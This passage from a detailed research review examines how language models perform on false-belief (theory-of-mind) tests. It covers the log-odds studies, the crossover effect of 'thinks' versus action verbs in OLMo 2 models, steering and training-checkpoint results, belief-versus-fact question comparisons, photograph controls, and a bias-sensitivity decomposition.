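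The format of the task doesn't explain the gap between models and people, since phrasing the task as a question made little difference. The choice of models matters more, because Trott and colleagues left out the strongest closed models and think it plausible that those would do better. Their results describe small and medium-sized open models and don't set an upper limit on what current systems can do.

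### Whether log-odds account for people's answers

Trott and colleagues were mainly interested in people. Children who hear more talk about thoughts and wishes tend to do better on false-belief tasks, and some psychologists believe that people learn much of this skill from language. A language model has learned from text alone, so researchers can use one to test how much of the skill can be learned that way.

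In both studies, the team predicted which location each person had named from the model's log-odds, the closing sentence and the order of the locations. They then added what the character saw as a predictor. If the log-odds already contained everything that affects people's answers, this addition should not improve the prediction.

Suppose a model's log-odds are 0.5 for both a false-belief story and the matching true-belief story, but 80% of people answer "box" for one and 20% for the other. The log-odds can't account for this difference, so adding what the character saw as a predictor would make predictions of people's answers much more accurate.

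Trott and colleagues found that what the character saw still significantly improved the prediction of human readers' answers when the regression included GPT-3's log-odds (χ² = 30.4). The same was true with log-odds from each of the 41 open-weight models and the seven larger ones. The share of Start answers also differed more between false-belief and true-belief stories for human readers than for any of the 41 models.

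This is evidence that something these models lack contributes to people's answers, but it doesn't show that the skill can't be learned from text. With any imperfect measure of what text teaches, the story itself would still explain some of the variation in people's answers. A model that tracked the character well but also strongly preferred one location would fail the test too, because its log-odds would mix the two. Trott and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models they tested. They also point out that these models were trained on orders of magnitude more text than most people encounter in a lifetime, which makes the shortfall more striking.

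The log-odds predicted some of the differences between passages, and for the best model they explained 26% of the variation in how strongly people favoured Start. In some models, they also slightly improved predictions that already accounted for what the character saw. Larger models did better on both measures. People and models therefore seem to share some tendencies that have little to do with what the character saw, including one that concerns the word "thinks".

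### The crossover between "thinks" and "goes to get"

GPT-3 already showed the pattern on two passage endings that have the same right answer. Its log-odds favoured the box, where the book used to be, after "Sean thinks the book is in the", but favoured the basket, where the book really was, after "Sean goes to get the book from the".

Kouwenhoven and colleagues examined the pattern in 17 open-weight models from six families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In what they call a crossover, "thinks" raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories, and the action sentence did the reverse. The clearest figures, each covering 48 passages, come from the four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text.

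| Story and closing sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| False belief, action | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| True belief, action | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |

(One sentence in the paper has "thinks" hurting performance on false-belief stories, but these figures and the rest of the paper show that it helps.)

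Testing only false-belief stories can make a biased model look accurate. Given "Sean thinks the book is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model is right 93.8% of the time when Sean has missed the move, but only 18.8% of the time, far below chance, when he has watched it, because it mostly answers "box" in both cases. The 7-billion-parameter model has the opposite problem with the action sentence, nearly always naming the real location whether or not Sean saw the move. A later section uses these figures to separate response bias from sensitivity.

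The table also shows that larger models do better on false-belief stories but can do worse on true-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same pattern across their whole sample, and they argue that accuracy on false-belief stories alone is a poor measure of progress. Young children, by contrast, find false beliefs harder. Adults in the human data did slightly worse on true-belief stories, but the difference was much smaller than in the models.

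Trott and colleagues found that the effect of "thinks" was stronger in larger models, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues found it about equally strong at every size. The two teams tested different models, and one measured the effect by which location the model chose, while the other measured it by whether the model was right.

The studies also differ in overall accuracy. The four figures for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 average 64%, about ten points below what Trott and colleagues report for the finished base model of that size. The finished model had gone through a further stage of training, and only Kouwenhoven and colleagues corrected for words that continue into longer ones. But they report that the further stage made no meaningful difference, so the source of the gap is unclear.

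Post-training changes the crossover but does not remove it. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models on false-belief stories with an action sentence, where base models are weak. Reasoning models did worse on those stories and on true-belief stories, so their answers depended even more on the closing sentence. Only two of the six families included reasoning models, and these were tested without their written reasoning, so the result may not carry over to normal use.

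### Why "thinks" might favour the old location

Linguists distinguish "thinks" from factive verbs such as "knows". A speaker who says "Sean knows that the book is in the basket" takes it for granted that the book is there. A speaker who says "Sean thinks that the book is in the basket" doesn't, and can suggest that Sean is wrong, because "knows" would have been more natural if the speaker were sure that the book was there and that Sean was aware of it. Trott and colleagues call this hint an anti-presupposition, a term from earlier work in linguistics.

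A reader of Sean's story knows that the book is in the basket. When the last sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the", the verb is a hint that the next word will not be the true location, and the only other place in the story is the box. Following this hint gives the right answer in a false-belief story and the wrong answer in a true-belief story, so a single preference for Start could produce both halves of the crossover.

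If the explanation is right, people should show the effect too. Trott and colleagues went back to the human data and found that people were also more likely to name the Start location after "thinks". In a regression on which location was chosen, the effect was 1.02 in people, compared with a median of 1.08 across the 41 models. About half the models had a stronger effect than people.

By contrast, what the character saw affected people more than any model. Trott and colleagues suggest that the hint in "thinks" comes from how people use the word, which a model can learn from many sentences where "X thinks" introduces something doubtful or false. To use what Sean saw, a model has to track who was where and when, which may be harder to learn from text.

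The explanation fits the results, but the passages weren't designed to test it. They compare "thinks" only with sentences about action, so either wording could cause the difference. "Goes to get the book from the" may favour the basket because a person can only get a book from where it is. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing other verbs, such as "believes" and "assumes". Testing "knows" would also help, since it should remove the hint while still describing Sean's mind.

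Kouwenhoven and colleagues also think that models may have learned a pattern from the many published false-belief stories, in which the answer to a question about what somebody thinks is nearly always the old location. The models would then be responding to a familiar kind of test as well as to the verb. To separate the two explanations, they propose training a model on text without such stories. Under either explanation, a model could also be keeping track of the character, with a strong preference for Start hiding it.

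### Adding and subtracting "thinks" inside a model

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tried to change the effect from inside a model using steering, the intervention described earlier. They chose the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters because its answers depended especially strongly on the closing sentence.

They recorded the activations at the last token of each passage and called the average difference between the two closing sentences the "think" vector. They built the vector for each scenario from the other 11 so that details of a scenario couldn't leak into its own test.

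Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12. The effects on accuracy were as follows:

| Story and closing sentence | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | Higher | Lower |
| False belief, "thinks" | Lower | Lower |
| True belief, action | Lower | Higher |
| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Higher |

Most of these results are consistent with the vector moving the answer towards Start when added and towards End when subtracted, which raises or lowers accuracy depending on which answer is right. The exception is that adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model less accurate. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the addition was redundant there and disrupted the model's processing.

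The experiment supports the view that the closing sentence affects the activations in a way that influences the answer. This effect may not be about thinking, because the two closing sentences also differ in using "in the" or "from the" and in describing a state or an action. The vector may reflect any of these differences. An intervention built from this contrast also doesn't test whether the model uses Sean's belief. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that asking factual questions about the stories during steering would help to show whether the vector changes more than it should. A later section describes interventions that target the character's belief itself.

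### How the pattern develops in training

The makers of OLMo 2 published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at many points in training. Researchers can test these checkpoints to see when an ability or a bias appears.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that each test a rule of grammar or meaning. The model reached 80% accuracy within 25 billion tokens of training text, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Its accuracy on BLiMP then remained stable, while its accuracy on the passages continued to fluctuate.

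The researchers also scored each size of OLMo 2 at 50 checkpoints spaced evenly across pre-training, giving a model credit only if it was right with both closing sentences. Scores on false-belief and true-belief stories diverged during pre-training. By the end, the smaller models did better on true-belief stories and the larger ones did better on false-belief stories, so the crossover exists before instruction tuning begins.

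Rivière and colleagues compared three sizes of OLMo 2 with models from the older Pythia family. The OLMo 2 models had been trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens by the end of the main stage of pre-training, and the Pythia models on about 300 billion. Pythia stayed at chance at every size, even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model did not improve much either. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved clearly, and they did so late in training. A model seems to need both size and a great deal of training text to improve.

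Rivière and colleagues also report that all their models did better on true-belief stories, which seems to contradict Kouwenhoven and colleagues. The likely reason is that they averaged accuracy over the whole of pre-training. The figures for the same 13-billion-parameter model show how much this matters:

| OLMo 2 13B | Average over pre-training (Rivière and colleagues) | End of pre-training (Kouwenhoven and colleagues) |
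|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 67.5% | 93.8% |
| False belief, action | 29.5% | 54.2% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 50.3% | 18.8% |
| True belief, action | 78.1% | 89.6% |
| All false-belief stories | 48.5% | 74.0% |
| All true-belief stories | 64.2% | 54.2% |

The average gives heavy weight to early training because the checkpoints were spaced logarithmically. If checkpoints came at 1 billion tokens, 2 billion, 4 billion and so on up to about 4 trillion, more than half would fall in the first 2% of training. For most of that early period, the model can't yet do the task and, after an action sentence, tends to favour the object's real location, which is the right answer in true-belief stories.

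Late in pre-training, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell rather suddenly on true-belief stories with "thinks" and rose at the same time on false-belief stories with an action sentence. In both cases the model had moved towards Start. It therefore did worse on true-belief stories than on false-belief stories at the end of training, even though it had done better on them on average. The choice of models adds to the apparent conflict. The smaller OLMo 2 models still did better on true-belief stories at the end of pre-training, and Rivière and colleagues did not test the 32-billion-parameter version, which did much worse on them.

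The sudden change makes rising accuracy on false-belief stories weaker evidence of growing understanding. Some of the rise comes from a general shift towards Start, which lowers the model's accuracy elsewhere. Rivière and colleagues point out that true-belief stories with "thinks" should be easy, because the character knows everything the reader knows. Later training did not fix the problem. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy with "thinks" stayed about the same through instruction tuning, while its accuracy on false-belief stories with an action sentence improved markedly.

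### Asking about the character who moved the object

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether what a character saw affects a model's predictions only about that character's beliefs. They kept each story but changed the name in the last sentence to the other character's. In the story about wine, David puts the wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The changed sentence is "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the correct answer is always "fridge", whether or not David saw her do it.

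At the last checkpoint of the main pre-training stage, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 favoured the garage when the sentence said that Marta "thinks". Among the other models, only the 14-million-parameter Pythia made this mistake. OLMo 2 also gave the garage a higher relative probability when David had missed the move, even though the question was about Marta.

The linguistic explanation of "thinks" would predict the first error, since the verb suggests a false belief whoever the subject is. The second error is more serious for claims about belief. On the original passages, a shift towards the garage when David misses the move counts as sensitivity to David's belief. If David missing the move also shifts the answer about Marta, part of the effect may come from a looser association, such as "somebody missed the move, so name the old place". The original passages can't be used to detect this,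 because they only test the answer about the person who might have missed the move.

The result comes from one model, and the study has no human data for the question about Marta. But the method is easy to apply to other models. A model that distinguished between the two characters would change its answer about David when David leaves the room, and give the same answer about Marta in both versions.

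## Comparing belief questions with fact questions

The studies that scored Sean's story by log-odds compared two versions of it that end in the same sentence. Researchers can also keep the story fixed and change the question. A model might complete "At the end of the story, the book was in the" with "basket", and "Sean thinks the book is in the" with "box". These different answers about the world and about Sean look like direct evidence that the model represents Sean's belief separately from reality.

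### From two answers to two records

The argument has three premises:

1. On a false-belief story, the model gives End as its answer to the fact question and Start as its answer to the belief question.
2. The two questions differ only in that one is about the world and the other is about the character's mind.
3. A model that kept only one record, of where the object really is, would give the same answer to both.

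The conclusion is that the model keeps a second record, of what the character believes.

The first premise has to hold within single stories, and average scores don't establish that. If a model gets 70 of 100 fact questions and 60 of 100 belief questions right, it may have answered both correctly in anywhere from 30 to 60 stories. Researchers using the argument should therefore count the stories in which both answers are right. The second premise is roughly true if the sentences are "The book is in the" and "Sean thinks the book is in the". It is less true if one of them also mentions the end of the story or has Sean walking somewhere to get the book.

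The third premise is the weak one. A model that represents only where the book is can still answer the belief and fact questions differently if the word "thinks" makes it avoid that place. The story has only two places, so a model that avoids the basket will name the box, even with no information about Sean. This is a realistic worry because the word "thinks" does push many models towards the old location.

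*Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) mentions a similar shortcut, assuming that the protagonist of a false-belief story will make a mistake. Partly for this reason, the researchers follow each belief question with a second question that tests comprehension of the story. But a question about where the object really is can't expose this shortcut, because a model using it has to identify the real location in order to choose a different one.

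### Four rules and four cells

Adding the true-belief version of the story gives four combinations of story and question. The table shows how a model following each of four simple rules would answer in each combination. The last row assumes that the story mentions the box first.

| Rule | False-belief story, fact question | False-belief story, belief question | True-belief story, fact question | True-belief story, belief question |
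|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track Sean's belief (all correct) | basket | box | basket | basket |
| Always report reality | basket | basket | basket | basket |
| Name the other place after a mental verb | basket | box | basket | box |
| Name the first-mentioned place | box | box | box | box |

A model that tracks Sean's belief and a model that reacts to the mental verb give the same answers on every false-belief story, so adding more of these stories would not distinguish them. They differ only on the belief question in the true-belief story, where tracking the belief gives "basket" and reacting to the verb gives "box". Therefore, a model shows evidence of belief tracking when the difference between its answers to the belief and fact questions disappears once Sean has watched the move.

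The four scores also have to be kept separate, because a model that always reports reality and a model that reacts to the verb each get three of the four answers right but fail on different stories. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes close to the third row, since after "thinks" it mostly named the old location whether or not the character had seen the move.

*Doing Things with Words* (2025) discusses two criteria that the psychologists Quesque and Rossetti proposed for theory-of-mind tests. "Non-merging" means that the test must require test-takers to keep their own view separate from the other person's, which a model that always reports reality does not do. "Mentalizing" means that a lower-level process, such as reacting to a verb, should not be enough to pass. The problem is worse for language models because they usually read the whole text, including what the character missed. The researchers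 call this "omniscient knowledge" and recommend choosing the simpler explanation whenever it accounts for the results.

A model that gets all four cells right may still be reacting to a mental verb combined with a phrase such as "while he is away". Researchers therefore also need to vary what stops Sean from seeing and to ask what Anna thinks.

Failure in the true-belief cell is also harder to interpret than it looks in the table. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* discusses children who do well on false-belief stories and then start to fail the true-belief version. Hedger and Fabricius attribute this to a rule about ignorance, but the cause may be that the question is odd. If Sean saw everything, he obviously knows where the book is, so asking where he thinks it is suggests that he might believe something else. A child who knows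 what Sean believes might then give the wrong answer. A model could likewise represent Sean's belief but answer incorrectly because of the hint in "thinks". If a model fails this cell, the difference between its answers to fact and belief questions is no longer evidence that it tracks the belief, though it may still do so.

### Seventy-six trials from a brain study

In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) compared belief questions with fact questions on four families of language models. They took the stories from their earlier work, in which they recorded the activity of single neurons in people. Surgeons make such recordings as standard preparation for brain surgery, according to Harvard Gazette's *single neurons linked to social reasoning identified for first time* (2021).

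The 76 trials came in pairs, each with a true-belief and a false-belief version. Each story was followed by a fact sentence, such as "Currently, the apple is on the", and a belief sentence, such as "Ned believes that the apple is on the". The paper gives story lengths of 81 to 191 words, but these figures are probably character counts, because the printed examples have only 17 to 29 words and the shortest is exactly 81 characters long.

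In one pair, Ned and "you" photograph an apple on a tree, and the wind blows it down while the photo develops. Ned has either left by then or watches it happen. In another, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter, and it either falls on the floor or stays there. In the third, Mary puts either fish or jewellery in a jewellery box, and her son then opens it. The correct answers are:

| Pair | False-belief version: fact / belief | True-belief version: fact / belief |
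|---|---|---|
| Ned's apple | ground / tree | ground / ground |
| Charles's wallet | floor / counter | counter / counter |
| Mary's son | fish / jewellery | jewellery / jewellery |

Of the paper's three pairs, only Ned's works like the story about Sean. In the other two, the fact changes between versions but the belief stays the same. Charles expects to find his wallet on the counter in both versions, and Mary's son expects jewellery in both. A model that always answers "counter" therefore gets both belief questions about Charles right. In the true-belief version of his story, nothing falls and the floor is never mentioned, so a model that avoids the real location after a mental verb has no other place in the story to name. These two pairs therefore can't serve as the true-belief cell.

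Jamali and colleagues took whichever of the two candidate words had the higher logit as the model's answer. They used this forced choice because some of the models would otherwise have written something irrelevant. They did not subtract a per-item baseline from the logits.

### What the models answered

The models were versions of Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2, downloaded in July 2023, with at most 40 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each kind of question.

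| Question | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Fact questions | 70% | 55–79% |
| Belief questions, true-belief trials | 68% | 56–77% |
| Belief questions, false-belief trials | 52% | 26–69% |

So the average model was nearly as accurate on belief questions as on fact questions when the belief was true, but it was at chance when the belief was false. This looks like a weak version of always reporting reality. The result also means the first premise of the argument often failed. If the models' accuracy on fact questions was the same in false-belief stories as overall, they answered both questions correctly in between 22% and 52% of those stories. The paper doesn't report the exact figure. The table has three cells instead of four because the paper gives a single score for all fact questions.

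Jamali and colleagues emphasise the effect of model size. Models with at least 12 billion parameters did significantly better on false-belief trials than those with 7 billion or fewer (p = 0.01), and a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA did best, at 69%. But all six of the larger models had also had further training on instructions, conversations or similar material, while most of the smaller ones had only learned to continue text. The best model's developer had tuned it for chat, role play and story-writing, which may matter for a test made of stories.

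The test is also small, with only 38 stories (half of 76). A model that guessed on all of them would score between about 34% and 66% in 95% of cases. A score of 69% is above that range, but it was the highest among more than a dozen models, and one of them might well have come close to it by luck.

Accuracy averaged 47% when Jamali and colleagues gave the models the unfinished sentences without the stories, and 55% when they kept the stories but shuffled the words. They conclude that the large models' results depend on the content of the stories and that word frequency can't explain them.

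Testing the models without the stories is a weak check for word preferences. Ned's belief sentence is the same in both versions, so without the story a model has to give the same word both times. "Tree" is right for one version and wrong for the other, so the model scores exactly 50% no matter how strongly it prefers one word. An average near 50% is therefore compatible with large preferences on individual items, and these would still affect the answers when the stories are included. The researchers compared each model's false-belief accuracy with its accuracy on the questions alone, but subtracting one accuracy from the other doesn't remove a preference from the underlying logits.

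### Single units and a decoder

Jamali and colleagues also looked inside the models for something like the neurons they had found in people. They treated each position in a layer's list of activations as an artificial neuron, or unit. This time they used the questions from the human study, such as "Where will Charles look for his wallet?", and averaged each unit's value over the words of the question. Both versions of a story are followed by the same question, so any difference in a unit's value between them must come from the story.

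For each unit, they compared the true-belief and false-belief trials with a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. In the 40-billion-parameter Falcon, 6.3% of units in layer 25 differed significantly, more than in any other layer. The larger models averaged 3.9% in their best layer and the smaller ones 0.6%. Responsive units were common in the middle and upper layers and almost absent near the input. In the human study, 49 of 212 neurons (23%) responded to the difference.

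The test's significance threshold is 5%, but far fewer than 5% of units should pass by chance, because the two versions of a story share most of their words and the test ignores this pairing. Falcon, for instance, had no responsive units up to layer 8. The 6.3% figure is therefore more notable than it seems. The shuffled stories are a better benchmark than the threshold, and in the larger models they produced significantly fewer responsive units than the intact stories did.

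For the decoding analysis, the researchers trained a classifier on all the units of a layer to tell true-belief trials from false-belief trials. They trained it on 75% of the trials and tested it on the rest, keeping pairs together, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Averaged over layers, its accuracy was 75% for the larger models and 67% for the smaller ones, with Falcon the highest at 81%. With shuffled stories, the average fell to 55%.

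The paper presents these results as evidence that the models represent other people's beliefs. However, the classifier learned only whether a belief was true or false, so it could sort Ned's story correctly without any information about where he thinks the apple is. By contrast, Jamali said in the Harvard Gazette's report that the neurons recorded in humans together gave a detailed picture of what another person believed, as well as whether those beliefs were true.

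The difference matters because a model could answer correctly without representing what the agent believes. If its activations encode "the apple is on the ground" and "Ned is wrong", and there are only two possible places, it can work out the answer "tree" when asked where Ned thinks the apple is. This is close to the rule that Hedger and Fabricius attribute to many children. The label may also correspond to something simpler than a belief. In the printed examples, the false-belief versions contain phrases such as "wasn't looking" and "is unaware", and Charles's wallet falls in one version but not in the other. Shuffling the words shows that individual words are not enough, but it also breaks up these phrases, so it can't distinguish a response to a phrase from a response to a belief.

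The researchers say that they used the classifier to examine whether there is a causal relationship between the units and the answers, but the classifier, like any probe, can't establish one. The smaller models' results suggest that activations can contain information that the answers don't reflect. Their activations allowed 67% correct classification, although their answers about false beliefs were no better than chance.

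### Older and newer scores

A year earlier, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, had found a much larger gap between GPT-3's accuracy on fact questions and on belief questions. They used ToMi, a set of program-generated stories about two people, an object and some containers, with distracting events added. Each of the 1,861 questions had two possible answers, the object's original location and its final one, and the researchers counted whichever GPT-3 assigned the higher likelihood as its answer. They also showed GPT-3 between 2 and 24 solved examples before each question.

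GPT-3 got 90–100% of the fact questions right, but only 55–60% of the belief questions. With four examples, it did best on true-belief questions, apparently because it simply named the object's most recent location, which in these stories is the real one. With more than eight examples, it did poorly on both kinds of belief question. Sap and colleagues argue that true-belief questions require theory of mind just as false-belief ones do. Their own result makes this doubtful, since naming the most recent location was enough to raise the true-belief score and doesn't require considering any character.

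*FANToM* (2023) moved the test from short stories to conversations. One question asks what breed a participant named Kailey would think Linda's dog is. One answer is based on everything said in the conversation, which the researchers call the omniscient view, and the other is based only on what Kailey knows. The researchers call a model's theory of mind "illusory" when it answers some questions correctly but fails others that need the same reasoning. They also found that extra training could raise scores on single question types above the human level, so a good score on one type of belief question may only reflect practice on that type.

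KaBLE, a newer set of questions that uses no stories, tests whether models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024, *Belief in the Machine*). In some of the questions, a user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, and the model should acknowledge the belief whether or not the statement is true. A later version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the user's belief was true to 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* reports that the newest of the 24 models were over 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true.

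Here, too, the truth interferes with the answer about belief. These mistakes are the opposite of those a model would make if the word "believe" pushed it away from the truth, so that habit can't be universal. But KaBLE provides little evidence about whether models track characters' beliefs. The user states the belief outright, so the model has nothing to infer, and a chatbot that tends to correct its users could fail even if it understood what they believe.

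In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite gap between belief questions and fact questions. They gave 54 open-weight models a set of written false-belief stories that people had also answered, and scored free-form written replies.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Belief questions, false-belief stories | 77.2% | 98.3% |
| Belief questions, true-belief stories | 89.2% | 98.8% |
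| Check questions | 29.6% | 67.3% |

The models did somewhat worse when the belief was false, and much worse still on the check questions. The paper's main text doesn't explain what the check questions are, so we can't assume they are equivalent to fact questions. People who answered the belief questions almost perfectly also got a third of the check questions wrong, which suggests that the check questions are hard or confusing. Results also depended on the size of the model and how Hou and colleagues presented the questions. Only two of the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did worse than people on the false-belief stories, and between 16 and 34 of the 54 models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on the presentation.

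### When one question is simply harder

GPT-3 scored about 35 points higher on fact questions than on belief questions, while the CogBattery models scored nearly 50 points higher on false-belief questions than on check questions. One kind of question can be harder than another for reasons unrelated to minds, so the first gap is not enough to conclude that GPT-3 lacks a grasp of belief, nor the second that the CogBattery models have an unusually good one.

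In ToMi, for instance, some belief questions are nested, such as where James thinks that Abby will look for an object, and no fact question is as complicated. Even the simplest belief question requires more than its factual counterpart, because the model has to find the old location, connect it with the right person and avoid giving the new one instead. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar burden in people, the "curse of knowledge", which makes it harder for anyone who knows the truth to judge what a less informed person thinks. Young children find this especially hard. Among the 230 children aged three to six in the study, the younger ones were just as likely as the older ones to pass a false-belief task that did not require them to overcome this curse.

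Two of the questions from Sean's story help narrow down the cause. The belief question on a true-belief story has the same correct answer as the fact question, so a lower score on the belief question means that its wording causes trouble. Jamali and colleagues' models scored 68% and 70% on these two questions, so the wording apparently had little effect, and their drop to 52% came from the belief being false. On a false-belief story, the memory question shows whether the model has merely lost track of the old location.

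These checks can't make the questions equally hard, and it isn't clear that they should. Some of the extra difficulty, like connecting a location with what Sean saw, is part of tracking a belief. It is less clear whether resisting the tendency to answer with the true location is also part of it. Psychologists who consider this a general skill would want a test that doesn't require it, but a model that always answers with the true location can't be said to *use* a record of Sean's belief, even if it has one.

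### Photographs, maps and signs

A model that passes all four cells and does equally well on the questions has kept an outdated version of the story separate from the current one and used each to answer the right question. But things without minds can also be out of date. The false-photograph task, which Deborah Zaitchik designed for children, asks about an outdated picture instead of an outdated belief.

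The two tasks can be almost word for word the same. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives an example with an ice cream van. In the belief story, Julia sees the van drive towards the lake but does not see it turn off to the town hall, and readers say where she will look for it. In the photograph story, Julia takes a picture of the van by a pond, the van drives to the market place, and readers say where it is in the picture.

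Most three-year-olds fail both tasks and most four-year-olds pass both, as *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* notes. This could mean that children acquire one general ability to handle outdated information at about age four. Researchers disagree about this kind of explanation, as *Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes. Some think that people have a dedicated, innate system for beliefs, while others think that false-belief understanding grows out of general skills such as working memory and inhibition.

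Brain researchers use the photograph stories as a control, looking for regions that are more active when people read the belief stories. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* found 15 studies that had made this comparison. The control stories in the standard set, described in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, are about outdated maps and signs as well as photographs. The false-belief stories reliably activate the brain regions associated with theory of mind more than these controls do. However, researchers have not validated people's scores on the task as a measure of how well they reason about false beliefs.

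The photograph is an imperfect match for Julia's belief because it correctly records that the van was by the pond, whereas Julia is mistaken about where the van is now. An outdated sign is closer to a belief in this respect because it is meant to describe the present.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, adapted the method from brain research to find units in language models that respond more strongly to stories requiring theory of mind than to control stories. An earlier attempt with very few stories had found no strong evidence of such units, so they had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, modelled on the ones from brain studies. For every unit, they compared the activations at the last token before the answer. Their method is stricter in one way than that of Jamali and colleagues (2023), because its control stories don't require theory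 of mind, whereas both kinds of trial in the 2023 study involve a character's belief. Testing whether these units affect the models' answers requires interventions.

Researchers can also use the control on a model's answers alone, without access to its activations. The story about Ned's apple even contains a photograph, although Jamali and colleagues didn't ask about it. With one more unfinished sentence, the pair would look like this:

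| Unfinished sentence | Ned leaves before the wind | Ned watches the apple fall |
|---|---|---|
| Currently, the apple is on the … | ground | ground |
| Ned believes that the apple is on the … | tree | ground |
| In the photo, the apple is on the … | tree | tree |

The second column is the informative one, because Ned has updated his belief and the photograph has stayed the same. A model that gives the older location whenever a sentence is about a belief or a picture would answer "tree" to both. A model that answers "ground" for Ned and "tree" for the photo has distinguished a person who can see from a picture that can't change. It might do this with one general mechanism that tracks what different sources contain, such as Ned and the photo. That would count against a special system for minds, but the model would still have a record of what Ned believes.

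## How bias and calibration change the conclusion

A model that names the tree when asked about Ned's belief may be tracking his belief or may just be biased towards the old location. Researchers who try to remove this kind of bias often say that they "calibrate" the model, but the word has two easily confused meanings.

*Bias correction* removes a preference that is present regardless of what the character has seen, by subtracting a baseline or moving the decision threshold. *Probability calibration* adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Bias correction can change which location counts as the model's answer. The usual method of probability calibration normally doesn't change the answer, but it changes the size of the log-odds and therefore the size of any log-odds gap between two questions.

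### Splitting the log-odds in two

For a question of type *q*, one can write a model's average log-odds as

log-odds(q, k) = b(q) + s(q) × k

where *k* is +1 for false-belief stories and −1 for true-belief stories. The term *b* is the midpoint of the two averages. It captures any lean towards Start (positive) or End (negative) that does not depend on what Sean saw. The term *s* is half the distance between the averages, so the full shift when Sean misses the move is 2*s*. The average shift of 1.5 that Trott and colleagues found across 41 models corresponds to an *s* of 0.75.

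The gap between the belief question and the fact question on a false-belief story is then

gap(false belief) = [b(belief) − b(fact)] + [s(belief) − s(fact)]

On a true-belief story, *k* is −1 and the second bracket changes sign:

gap(true belief) = [b(belief) − b(fact)] − [s(belief) − s(fact)]

The gap on false-belief stories therefore mixes bias with sensitivity. Subtracting the second gap from the first and halving the result removes both *b* terms and leaves s(belief) − s(fact). In these invented cases, three quite different models have the same gap on false-belief stories:

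| Model | Belief log-odds, false / true belief | Fact log-odds, both stories | Gap, false belief | Gap, true belief | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks Sean's belief | +2 / −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reacts to "thinks" | +2 / +2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Does some of both | +2 / +1 | −2 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

A forced choice can't tell the last two models apart, because both name the box every time they read "thinks".

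Subtracting s(fact) corrects for a shift that affects every answer. If Sean's absence raises the log-odds by 3 on the belief question and by 2 on the fact question, most of the effect is unrelated to Sean's beliefs. Researchers should still publish the two values separately, because the difference can also be large when s(fact) is negative, which would be a strange result and not evidence of belief tracking.

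b(fact) may reflect knowledge as well as bias. The book always ends up in the basket, so a strongly negative value may mean that the model knows where the book is, that it favours the latest location, or that it favours the word "basket". Only stories that end differently can separate these explanations, such as one in which Anna takes the book out and puts it back in the box. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports a recency effect in a similar test, where a text gives an object's true colour and a character's belief about it in random order. The effect made base models fail the question about the true colour until the researchers placed a few completed examples before the text.

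### When bias and sensitivity do not simply add up

With only two kinds of story, *b* and *s* always reproduce the two averages exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model. To call *b* the bias, we have to assume that the lean towards Start is equally strong in both kinds of story.

That could easily be false. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that the verb "thinks" interacts with patterns learned from typical false-belief stories. If "while he is away" strengthens the pull of "thinks" towards the old location, *s* includes the extra pull even though it comes from a familiar combination of phrases. The formula can't detect this, so researchers still have to vary what stops Sean from seeing the move.

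The conclusion also depends on whether effects are measured in log-odds or probabilities. A shift of 1.5 in log-odds raises the two-way share of "box" from 50% to 82% if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.6% if they start at 4. Effects that are additive in log-odds are not additive in probability, so a strong bias toward one answer can hide real sensitivity if we look only at probabilities or accuracy.

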